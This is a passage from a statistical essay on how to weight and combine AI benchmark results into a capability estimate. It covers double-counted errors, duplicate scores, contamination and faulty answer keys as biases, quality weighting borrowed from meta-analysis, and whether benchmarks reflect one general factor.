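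The study's weighted and unweighted runs gave similar results. If the derivation is roughly right, the large data sets had already lost their advantage in the unweighted run, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a large data set dominates.

The factor of 9 comes from treating the published error bar as three standard deviations. If an experimenter meant one standard deviation, the tuned likelihood has nine times the correct precision, whatever the size of the data set.

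The study's informative priors weaken the effect of the double correction. Each parameter has a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of one-sixth of its allowed range. For a model with a single parameter that is itself the predicted value, and a prior variance of v, the tuning condition becomes

N/(βs²) = 9/s² − 1/v.

The number of points still has no effect on the total. But the prior now supplies some of the precision needed to match the error bar, so the data supply less and their weights matter less. If the prior alone makes the curve's standard deviation smaller than a third of the error bar, no value of β gives a match. This may be why the team found no best value for Miekeley and Felix's experiment. They also suggest that its very wide error bars are the likely cause.

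None of this is needed for an ordinary benchmark summary. The score is a single value, and an analyst can convert its standard error to the capability scale and use it directly in the Gaussian likelihood. Inventing individual answers and tuning them until the capability estimate had the published standard error would produce the same likelihood.

### One result entered several times

Databases of benchmark results often contain several scores for the same system on the same benchmark. Zhu's table has 4,605 rows, one per score, covering 3,796 pairs of system and benchmark. About 9% of the pairs (357) have more than one score, and they supply a quarter of the rows. The model treats every row as a separate observation with its own independent error.

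Some benchmarks have more repeated scores than others. GPQA Diamond has one score for each of its 255 systems, but Terminal-Bench has 202 scores for 59 systems, an average of 3.4 each. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, has 115 scores for 39 systems. For an average system that took both tests, Terminal-Bench is therefore counted more than three times as often as GPQA Diamond, although nobody chose to give it more weight.

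Repeated scores are not always copies. They may come from different evaluators or settings, in which case each adds some information. But they share the same questions and any special strength or weakness the system has on them. By the design-effect formula for grouped questions, m scores whose errors have a correlation of r carry as much information as

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3.4 scores on Terminal-Bench are worth about 1.5, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth 1.1. Treating them as independent would make the standard error of Terminal-Bench's contribution 1.5 to 1.8 times too small.

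The duplicates also affect the scale. Of the 809 additional rows, 310 belong to the ten anchor benchmarks that Zhu uses to set the scale, and nearly all of the 310 come from five older tests such as MMLU. Systems with several published scores therefore have extra influence on the anchors' difficulties and slopes. The effect on Zhu's main result, the trend in AI prices, is probably smaller. In the first version of the analysis, uncertainty in capability accounted for a median of about 5% of the variance in the price index's monthly movements, and the rest came from the sample of prices. A single system's capability estimate can still look much too certain.

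The simplest remedy is to average the scores for each pair and enter the result once. Raising the likelihood of each of m equally precise scores to the power 1/m has the same effect on the estimate. Both methods are right if the errors are entirely shared, and somewhat cautious if they are not. A model with one error term per pair, common to all of that pair's scores, can estimate how much of the error is shared.

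### Suites that share questions

Two benchmarks with different names can contain the same questions. Zhu's table lists both BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks that includes BoolQ. The overlap does little harm there, because only eight systems have SuperGLUE scores. Such overlap matters more when an analyst combines a published index with the benchmarks that went into it.

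Suppose two benchmarks have n₁ and n₂ questions, m of them in common, and every question contributes the same variance. If both scores use the same answers to the shared questions, their errors have a correlation of

m/√(n₁n₂).

An analyst can calculate the correlation between the benchmarks' errors from the lists of questions, without seeing any answers. The correlation is lower if the system answered the shared questions separately for each benchmark, because then only the error from the choice of questions is shared.

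In the running example, suppose all 50 questions in C also appear among the 200 in B. Precision weighting would then count each of those 50 questions twice. It would give the combination of B and C a standard error of 0.126, but the true figure would be 0.150. The right weight for C is zero, because B alone has a standard error of 0.141 and adding C would make the estimate less precise, even though the calculated standard error would fall.

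### Run-to-run variation added again

The binomial standard error of a single run already includes the randomness in a system's answers, so an analyst who also adds the variance between repeated runs counts that randomness twice. How much this matters depends on V, the variance between questions, and W, the variance between answers to the same question.

In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, which add up to the binomial variance of 1/4. The next table extends the example to a score averaged over six runs of a 200-question benchmark.

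| How the analyst calculates the standard error | Result (points) | Weight relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| From the spread of the 200 question averages | 2.4 | 1 |
| Binomial formula with 200 answers | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| Binomial formula with 200 answers, plus the variance between runs | 4.6 | 0.27 |
| Binomial formula with 1,200 answers | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Only the method in the top row is correct. The binomial formula with 200 answers overstates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for averaging six runs, and adding the variance between runs overstates it further. Using 1,200 answers counts each question six times.

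Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove this error from a single-run score. In Miller's example, the model would then be certain to get each question right or certain to get it wrong. W would fall to zero, but V would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total would stay the same.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, avoids the mistake in the bottom row by treating repeated answers to one question as a cluster. But it attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to repeated sampling of the same question. Miller found that increase on DROP, where the clusters are different questions about one passage. An analyst who corrected for passages and then applied the same factor again for repeated runs would divide DROP's weight by nine twice.

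Sampling error can also be counted twice when a variance is estimated from scatter. In Epoch AI's current index, a benchmark with a typical noise level counts as 25 questions, and that noise already includes sampling error. If the benchmark has 30 questions, the binomial sampling variance at a score of 50% is about 83% of the noise variance, so adding it again would raise the total by about 83%. An analyst who wants separate terms has to subtract the sampling variance from the noise variance first.

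### One term for each source of error

An analyst can avoid these mistakes by listing every source of error before choosing any weights and assigning each source to a single term in the model.

| Source of error | What reduces it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | More independent questions | The binomial likelihood or the standard error |
| Questions that come in groups | More groups | A clustered standard error, which replaces the ordinary one |
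| Randomness in the answers | More runs | The same standard error, with no separate term |
| Software, prompts and settings | Results from other set-ups | An error shared by all scores from one set-up |
| A wrong difficulty or slope | Results for more systems | An error for each benchmark, shared by all systems |
| A system's unusual strength on one benchmark | More benchmarks | An error for each pair of system and benchmark |
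| Questions shared between benchmarks | Removing the overlap | A correlation between the two scores |

With only one system's summaries, an analyst cannot distinguish between errors caused by set-ups, difficulties and unusual strengths. All three then belong in τ², and no other term should include them. An exponent should be 1 unless the analyst can name the error it represents and no other term already covers that error.

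The last step is to check the intervals by simulation. The analyst picks a true capability, generates each error in the list once, produces the summaries that a publication would report, and runs the full analysis on them. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true value. Where possible, the simulation should generate individual questions and runs, because an analyst who draws scores directly from the standard errors used in the analysis cannot detect that those standard errors are wrong.

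When the errors are normally distributed and the weights are fixed, a formula gives the same answer as a simulation. The table shows the results for the running example if the true τ² is 0.207.

| Analysis | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 0.02 | 0.44 | 9% |
| Sampling error and 1/N exponents | 0.11 | 0.29 | 55% |
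| Sampling error and τ² | 0.28 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Sampling error, τ² and 1/N exponents | 0.30 | 0.42 | 84% |

Correcting for size twice makes the estimate less accurate, because most of the weight goes to the shortest benchmark. It also makes the intervals too narrow, because that benchmark's exponent is above 1.

The 95% coverage in the third row depends on knowing τ². If an analyst instead estimates τ² from the scatter of three benchmarks with negligible sampling error, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average would contain the true value only 81% of the time. Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom accounts for the uncertainty in τ² and widens the 95% interval to 4.30 standard errors on either side.

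## Benchmark quality: why a lower weight does not remove a bias

In the simulated checks on the running example, every error had an average of zero, so an analyst who allowed for its variance got intervals that contained the true value as often as claimed. But errors in poor benchmarks often push scores in one direction. An AI system may have seen the questions during training, or its developer may have chosen favourable test settings, and either would tend to raise the score.

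Noise, such as sampling error, scatters scores around the right value, while bias shifts them to one side. Raising a benchmark's likelihood to an exponent below 1 can account for extra noise, but it cannot correct a bias because the likelihood's peak stays in the same place.

### Two benchmarks, one of them biased

Suppose benchmark 1 gives an unbiased estimate of capability with variance v₁, and benchmark 2 gives an estimate that is too high by b, with variance v₂. If benchmark 2 has the exponent w, its share of the total weight is

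h = (w/v₂)/(1/v₁ + w/v₂),

and the combined estimate is on average too high by hb. Halving the share halves the bias, but only an exponent of 0, which deletes the benchmark, removes it.

In the next table, each benchmark has 500 questions, a score near 50% and a slope of 1, so each variance is about 0.008. The system has trained on the second benchmark's questions, and this contamination raises the second estimate by 0.4, or about ten percentage points.

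| Treatment of the biased benchmark | Its share | Bias in the combined estimate | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 50% | 0.20 | 0.063 | 11% |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 33% | 0.13 | 0.073 | 56% |
| Exponent of 0.2 | 17% | 0.07 | 0.082 | 89% |
| Bias term with a standard deviation of 0.4 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.087 | 95% |
| Deleted | 0% | 0 | 0.089 | 95% |

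The bias term is an unknown error in benchmark 2, with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. It raises the benchmark's variance from 0.008 to 0.168. When benchmark 2 is the only data, the 95% interval widens from ±0.18 to ±0.80, enough to include the true capability. An exponent of 0.5 would widen the interval only to ±0.25, which would miss the true capability because the estimate is 0.4 too high.

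For a single system, a bias term centred on zero works like the between-benchmark variance and is equivalent to an exponent, which is 0.048 here. If benchmark 2 had 10,000 questions, its share of the weight would stay at 5% with the bias term but rise to 91% with a fixed exponent of 0.5.

If the same contamination affects both benchmarks, every weighted average is too high by b, whatever the exponents. A shared bias term would widen the combined standard deviation to 0.40, and adding more contaminated benchmarks would hardly reduce it. To get the same effect with exponents, the analyst would have to lower all of them each time they added another benchmark.

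A bias term can also have a prior that is not centred on zero, and then no exponent can have the same effect. In the running example, suppose the analyst believes that leaked questions raised A's estimate of 1.0 by about 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The analyst subtracts 0.3 from the estimate and adds 0.04 to its variance. If sampling error is the only other error, the combined estimate is 1.39. An exponent that gave A the same precision would leave its estimate at 1.0, and the combined estimate would be 1.47.

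### Wrong answer keys

Errors in an answer key shift the score, even though they look like noise because they affect scattered questions. If a share e of the questions has a wrong key and the system gets no credit for those questions, a system that would score p with a perfect key scores (1 − e)p. The table shows the effect of 5% wrong keys.

| Score with a perfect key | Recorded score | Shift in log-odds | Information left |
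|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 90% |
| 80% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 79% |
| 95% | 90.3% | −0.72 | 49% |
| 98% | 93.1% | −1.29 | 28% |

The last column shows how much precision would remain if the analyst knew the share of wrong keys and corrected for it. An exponent could represent the loss of precision, but not the shift in the estimate. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for a system whose true accuracy is 98% would be 1.29 too low, with a standard error of 0.125. An exponent of 0.28 would widen the standard error to 0.24, and the estimate would still be more than five standard errors too low.

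If an analyst fits a benchmark's difficulty and slope to scores marked with the same faulty key, the fitted values offset part of the shift. They cannot offset all of it, because a logistic curve that rises to 100% cannot fit scores that level off at 95%. Strong systems therefore appear closer together than they are. In the table, the distance between the weakest and strongest systems shrinks from 3.9 to 2.7, although their order stays the same.

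Recent audits have found much higher error rates in difficult benchmarks. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, according to Digital Applied (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Scores then rose across the board while rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had incorrect or misleading answers, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

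The best systems make few real mistakes, so faulty answer keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, between 42% and 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

Wrong labels can also favour some systems over others. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a coding benchmark paper, cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. If the training data contain the same systematic errors as the test, larger models can learn to reproduce them and get credit for wrong answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites the same research's finding that label errors can lead users to choose a worse model.

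### Faulty tests and remembered solutions

In SWE-bench Verified, faulty grading and contamination make each other worse. The benchmark runs hidden tests on the code that an AI system writes. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved any of these 138 consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a function's name, and others checked for features that the description did not ask for.

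Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, more than the earlier error rate estimate of 5% to 10% on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The true share may be higher than 16%, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

A system that has never seen the solutions will usually fail the flawed tasks, but one that has memorized the solutions may pass them. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

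Suppose two systems each solve 95% of the 418 tasks without known flaws, and one also solves 31 flawed tasks from memory. They would score 79% and 86%, a difference of 0.43 in log-odds, or about four times the standard error of either score. A longer benchmark with the same faults would only make the difference look more certain. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, which is equivalent to giving the benchmark an exponent of 0.

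### Who produced the score

A score can be biased even if the questions are sound, because someone with an interest in the result may have produced it. Of the 4,605 scores that Zhu used, 26.0% come from the systems' developers, 33.9% from third-party leaderboards and 23.3% from Epoch AI's own tests. The other 16.8% have no attribution. Developers supply 40% of the scores on the ten anchor benchmarks, which link older systems to newer ones, but only 19% of the scores on the rest. Any tendency by developers to report flattering results would therefore most affect the benchmarks that set the scale.

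Developers also choose how to present their competitors. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Eight reran the competing models under a common set-up, and eight included an evaluation by a third party.

Reporting the best of several runs also raises a score. The best of five runs with the same expected score is on average 1.16 run-to-run standard deviations above the mean. For a coding agent with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points, that adds about 1.3 points. Leaving out benchmarks on which a system did badly similarly raises its overall estimate, and changing the weighting exponents cannot restore the missing scores.

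The typical gap between developers' scores and independent ones is hard to establish. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compares developers' scores with Artificial Analysis's measurements on thirteen benchmarks, but the test settings may differ, so selective reporting is only one possible cause of a gap. Where no independent score exists, Reuel and colleagues propose labelling the developer's score "first-party only". The label warns readers of a possible bias but does not estimate its size.

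Some suspected biases turn out to be small. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out changed one model's score by 0.1 points. Scores rose significantly, however, when Epoch AI upgraded the software and limits under which models attempt the tasks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* checked whether GPT-5.4 favoured its own answers when grading. When a different model regraded the same answers, GPT-5.4's score changed by only 0.22 points, so a low quality weight for self-grading would have discarded good data.

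### Benchmarks that work differently for newer systems

A system that has trained on a benchmark's questions should do better on it than its other results predict. Zhu tested for this with an extra term in the curve:

log-odds of the score = a(C − D − γc) + error,

where c is 1 for the later group of systems and 0 for the earlier group. A negative γ means that the benchmark is easier for later systems of the same capability. The test also allows for the flattening of scores near 100%, which could otherwise look like a difference between the groups.

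The main test in Zhu's pre-registered plan compares systems released before and after a benchmark's publication. Seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the systems, so Zhu relied on a second test that groups systems by year of release. It flagged six of the nine anchors with enough data: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and the science test ARC.

The flags are consistent with contamination but do not prove it. Developers supplied most of the scores on five of the six flagged benchmarks, but on none of the three that passed. A change in how developers ran or reported their tests could therefore produce the same pattern. That would not explain the flag on the sixth, GPQA Diamond, because Epoch AI ran all of those tests itself. Independent testing does not remove contamination, since a system that has seen the questions has an advantage whoever runs the test.

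Passing the second test is not strong evidence that a benchmark is sound. The main test flagged all three anchors it could assess, including two that passed the second test. Only MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, received no flags, and it was too old for the main test to assess.

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six flagged anchors. The order of 496 systems hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in the log price of AI services at constant capability changed much more. The table shows this estimated fall under three treatments of the error in the capability estimates.

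| Treatment | All ten anchors | Six removed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw several plausible capabilities for each system | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Shrink imprecise estimates towards the average for their time | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

The first treatment was the one Zhu had planned in advance, and its interval includes no change at all.

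A bias can distort the gaps between systems without affecting a rank correlation, which uses only their order. Suppose two older systems have capabilities of 1.0 and 1.2, two newer ones have 2.0 and 2.2, and contamination raises the estimate for each newer system by 0.5. The order is unchanged, so the rank correlation is 1, but the estimated gap between the generations grows from 1.0 to 1.5. Among hundreds of systems spread over a wide range, moderate shifts mostly swap systems that were already close in rank, which hardly affects the correlation.

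To build a price index, Zhu estimates how steeply log prices rise with capability and uses that slope to value the improvement in the systems on sale. The slope comes from comparing systems on sale in the same month, so it depends on how far apart the scale places them. With the capability estimates treated as exact, removing the six anchors barely changed the improvement, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but cut the typical slope from 1.00 to 0.48.

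Removing benchmarks also makes the capability estimates noisier, which alone would flatten the slope. But the second treatment, which is meant to correct for noise, still gives a difference of 0.40, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

### Quality scores in medical research

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to weight studies by quality. Reviewers score each trial on features such as blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Some analysts then give higher-scoring trials more weight. In 1994 the epidemiologist Sander Greenland called quality scoring "perhaps the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity" (quoted in the University of Bristol lecture slides *Investigating and dealing with bias*). Greenland objected that a single score mixes facts with arbitrary judgements and can hide why studies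 disagree.

Later work showed how arbitrary the scores could be. In 1999 Jüni and colleagues used 25 quality scales to divide one set of trials into high and low quality, and the results of comparing the two groups depended on the scale. Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005), in *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, weighted the items of a single checklist in five ways. The five versions ranked the same 28 studies differently, especially those of middling quality. *Quality of studies included* cites an analysis of 276 trials that found no association between treatment effects and two common quality measures, including double blinding.

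Greenland and Keith O'Rourke objected in 2001 that weighting studies by quality does not remove their biases, even if the quality score is perfectly reliable. If study i has bias bᵢ and a share hᵢ of the weight, the average has a bias of Σ hᵢbᵢ. Quality weights change the shares but leave every bias in the sum. They also move the shares away from the inverse-variance values, which increases the sampling error if the studies differ only by chance.

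Suhail Doi, who defends quality scores, replies that critics judged them by how well they predict the size and direction of each study's bias. *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* (2008) uses the scores for a different purpose, to adjust for measured differences in the studies' methods instead of inferring a variance from the disagreement between their results. In *Stratification by quality-induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials*, Stone, Gurunathan and colleagues re-analyse the example with 25 scales and question whether dividing trials into quality groups is a sound way to look for bias.

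The defence has some force for benchmarks. Three scores say little about the between-benchmark variance, so facts about how each benchmark was made could help. Lower weights also improve accuracy when the direction of a bias is unknown. For the two benchmarks at the start, the share with the smallest average squared error satisfies

h/(1 − h) = v₁/(v₂ + b²),

which treats the squared bias as extra variance. But contamination and selective reporting usually raise scores, so their effects do not cancel when an analyst averages many benchmarks.

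Some researchers now use quality only to decide which studies to include. *Evidence Synthesis in Harm Assessment of Medicines* sets a minimum quality score of 0.7 because of concerns that quality weights could bias the result. Each study then gets a quality weight of either 0 or 1, but the choice of cut-off is still a judgement.

### Models with a bias term

Other statisticians put the bias itself into the model. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe several versions. In the simplest, by Spiegelhalter and Best, every study has an error with variance σ_E² because its setting differs from the one of interest, and a less rigorous study has a further error with variance σ_I². Its quality weight is

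q = σ_E²/(σ_E² + σ_I²).

Spiegelhalter and Best gave randomised trials a weight of 1, patient registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. In the formula, a lower weight means a larger error variance. If the between-benchmark variance is 0.207, as in the running example, a benchmark with a weight of 0.5 has twice that variance and one with a weight of 0.2 has five times as much. The method still assumes that the biases average zero or that the analyst has already subtracted them.

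Welton and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, the biases of high-risk studies vary around a common mean with variance η², and that mean has a prior with mean b₀ and variance φ². The analyst subtracts b₀ from each high-risk study's estimate. The variance η² limits the influence of any single high-risk study. The variance φ² remains however many high-risk studies there are, because they all share the same uncertain mean.

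Welton and colleagues estimate these quantities from earlier collections of high-risk and low-risk studies. To do the same for benchmarks, an analyst would need results for many systems on both leaked and unleaked versions of the same tests, or scores from developers and independent evaluators under identical settings.

When an analyst is unsure whether a benchmark is contaminated, a model by Verde is more suitable. It gives each study a probability of being biased and averages over the biased and unbiased cases. With enough studies, an analyst can instead relate the studies' results to their features. Zhang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2023) use this approach to estimate what a hypothetical ideal study would find. Zhu's test for differences between earlier and later systems is a simple step toward this approach.

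Astronomers use bias terms to reconcile telescopes. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Concordance for Astronomical Instruments via Multiplicative Shrinkage*, analysed X-ray sources that several instruments had observed. The number of photons an instrument records depends on the brightness of the source and on the instrument's effective area, which measures how efficiently it collects light. After adjusting for known factors such as exposure time, the model is

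log(expected count) = B + G,

where B is the logarithm of the instrument's effective area and G that of the source's brightness. Earlier calibration supplies a prior for each B, with a typical error of up to about 20%. One detector gave systematically lower brightness estimates than two others. The model corrects its effective area instead of merely reducing its weight.

Benchmarks correspond to the instruments, and AI systems to the sources. Adding a constant to every instrument's B and subtracting it from every source's G leaves all the predictions unchanged, so only the priors can correct an error that every instrument shares. Likewise, only the priors can correct for contamination that raises all of a system's scores equally.

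## Which capability the weights define

Using bias terms or between-benchmark variances assumes that a system's capability has one right value. If it does, every set of weights estimates that value, and the choice of weights affects only how precise the estimate is. But if the benchmarks measure different skills, part of their disagreement is not error, because a system may be better at coding than at mathematics. The weights then determine which mixture of skills the average describes.

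### Two skills and two rankings

Suppose system X has a capability of 2.2 in coding and 1.2 in mathematics, and system Y has 1.6 in both. With a weight of v on coding and 1 − v on mathematics, X's average is 1.2 + v and Y's is always 1.6. X ranks higher whenever v is above 0.4.

| Weight on coding | Weight on mathematics | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.7 | 1.6 | X |
| 30% | 70% | 1.5 | 1.6 | Y |

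These capabilities have no sampling error, so asking more questions would not settle which system is better. Precision weighting would still rank one system above the other, but the order would depend on how many questions each test happened to have. If the mathematics test has 2,000 questions and the coding test has 1,000 equally informative ones, coding gets a third of the weight and Y ranks higher. Adding 500 coding questions would raise coding's share to 43% and put X ahead, although neither system had changed.

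Even with a between-benchmark variance in the model, the weights define the capability being estimated. If that variance is large, the weights are nearly equal, and the target is whatever mix of skills benchmark developers happened to test.

The uncertainty also depends on the target. In the running example, the plain average has a standard error of 0.11 as a measure of only those three skills, but about 0.26 if the three benchmarks represent a wider set.

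### Near-duplicate benchmarks

Weighting every benchmark equally gives more weight to the skills that more benchmarks test. With one coding test and one mathematics test, X averages 1.7 and Y averages 1.6. Adding a second mathematics test that measures almost the same thing as the first gives mathematics two-thirds of the weight. X's average then falls to 1.53, and Y moves ahead.

An analyst can detect this kind of overlap from the scores of many systems. The first step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks and arrange the results in a matrix. The matrix has one eigenvalue, λ, for each benchmark, and the eigenvalues show how much of the variation lies along each of several uncorrelated directions. The effective number of benchmarks is

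k²/Σλ²,

where k is the actual number. It equals k if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1 if they all rank and space the systems identically.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix, so a small case needs only arithmetic. Suppose the two mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.3 with the coding test. The diagonal of the matrix contributes 3, and each pair appears twice, which gives

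9/(3 + 2 × (0.95² + 0.3² + 0.3²)) = 1.7.

The three benchmarks therefore count as 1.7.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied this formula to 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and also got 1.7. Two of the six, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective number by less than 0.02 but dropped the top model to fourth. The top model changed in 38% of 10,000 random draws of the weights, or in 12% if the weights stayed close to equal. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

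Most of the ranking was more stable than first place. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten when MMLU-Pro was excluded. With thousands of models, the top models are so close that small changes in the weights can reorder them.

Extra benchmarks can still be useful when the effective number is low. If all the benchmarks measured one capability perfectly, their scores would be perfectly correlated and the effective number would be 1. With some independent noise in each score, averaging ten of them would still be much more precise than using one. Shared questions cause a different kind of correlation, between the errors in the scores. Near-duplicates distort an average only if there are several skills and the duplicates favour one of them.

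The effective number also depends on which systems the analyst includes. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated 1.88 for 458 models on the same six benchmarks and 2.86 for the better half of those models. Selection alone could produce this increase, so it does not show that strong models differ in more ways than weak ones. Keeping only the better half removes much of the variation in overall capability but leaves most of the other variation, including noise. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation, this selection would raise the effective number from 1.88 to about 3.5.

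More varied benchmarks give a higher effective number. Wang found one of 7.1 for 49 models on 31 benchmarks that included coding, agent tasks and images.

### Evidence for one dominant factor

Benchmarks on different subjects tend to rank systems similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

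Factor analysis models such correlations as the result of a few underlying abilities, called factors. One factor usually dominates. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for a different collection, with up to three factors larger than chance would produce.

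The result depends on which benchmarks go into the analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, which was not among the five, had a correlation of only 0.04 with one of them, the coding test HumanEval.

A dominant factor can also arise without a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises all the scores. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, but the scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But if a developer in a contingent world concentrated on one skill, the system's other skills could lag far behind, and its overall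 score would depend heavily on the weights.

### Two tests that disagree

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether "economic" benchmarks measure something that academic ones do not. It runs two tests on a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve are economic, meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with tools.

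The structural test compares the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix with those of random data of the same size. A factor counts as real if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random ones.

| Factor | Observed eigenvalue | Threshold from random data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 9.53 | 1.79 |
| Next largest | 0.91 | 1.57 |

Only one factor passes, so by this test the economic benchmarks do not form a separate group. There are twelve benchmarks, but the eigenvalues imply an effective number of about 1.6.

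In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero, so by this test a single number leaves out some useful information.

Zhu's explanation is that, with only 96 configurations, a second factor must be fairly large to stand out from random data, whereas a modest improvement in prediction is easier to detect. The gain was similar for the eight academic benchmarks, so it does not show that economic tasks need a skill of their own.

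The predictive gain from using three factors appeared with linear regression methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, although those predicted less well overall. The comparison also favored the three factors, because their weights came from the data while the average weighted every benchmark equally. A single index with better weights might achieve some of the same gain.

Zhu also checked how much of the dominant factor reflects general progress over time. In a three-factor extraction, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Removing the trend with release date lowered this to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-percentage-point rise to a 33-point fall. The trend may therefore explain a substantial part of the agreement between benchmarks or none of it.

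### Model size and the general factor

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asks whether the general factor is really a measure of model size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from BBH and compared three approaches:

- Latent factor models, which come from psychology, infer abilities from scores and allow for measurement error.
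- Observational scaling laws summarise the scores by their main directions of variation and use those to predict other scores, without separating out measurement error.
- Kearns's "structured capabilities" model infers abilities with measurement error but lets a model's size influence them.

An ordinary factor model of the raw scores produced one factor that explained 72% of the shared variance and correlated moderately with size. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

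Kearns's own results suggest a different explanation for the change. The structured model also converts scores to a form of log-odds that allows for guessing. A version with this conversion but no size term split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion therefore seems to have broken up the general factor, and adding size made little difference. In Zhu's data, a log-odds conversion instead raised the largest factor's share to 92%. That share evidently depends too much on how scores are converted to be a reliable measure of how many capabilities there are.

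The structured model predicted unseen tasks somewhat better than observational scaling laws. Kearns fitted each prediction to the weakest 80% of scores on a task and tested it on the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for the scaling laws, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A single task accounts for about 70% of the difference.

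### Systems that specialise

The most direct evidence of separate skills comes from systems that repeatedly do better or worse than a single capability predicts. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also found that Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. They call the contrast weak evidence that the developers have different priorities. Contamination or a favourable test set-up could produce the same pattern on a single benchmark.

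Later results cover more benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with separate indices for the two fields. The advantage in software engineering has lasted through most generations, which would be unlikely by chance. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics indices within one point of their general index. A developer's specialisation can change, so an error term estimated from its older systems may not suit its new ones.

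These departures are small compared with the general differences between systems. In the data of Ho and colleagues, a single capability explained on average 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The choice among reasonable weights will hardly affect a comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it can decide which of two leading systems from the same year ranks higher.

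### Weights as a statement of purpose

One reply is to accept that the weights define the capability being estimated, and to state them openly. Consumer price indices, for example, weight goods by their share of household spending. A household that spends differently faces a different rate of inflation, but neither figure is a mistake.

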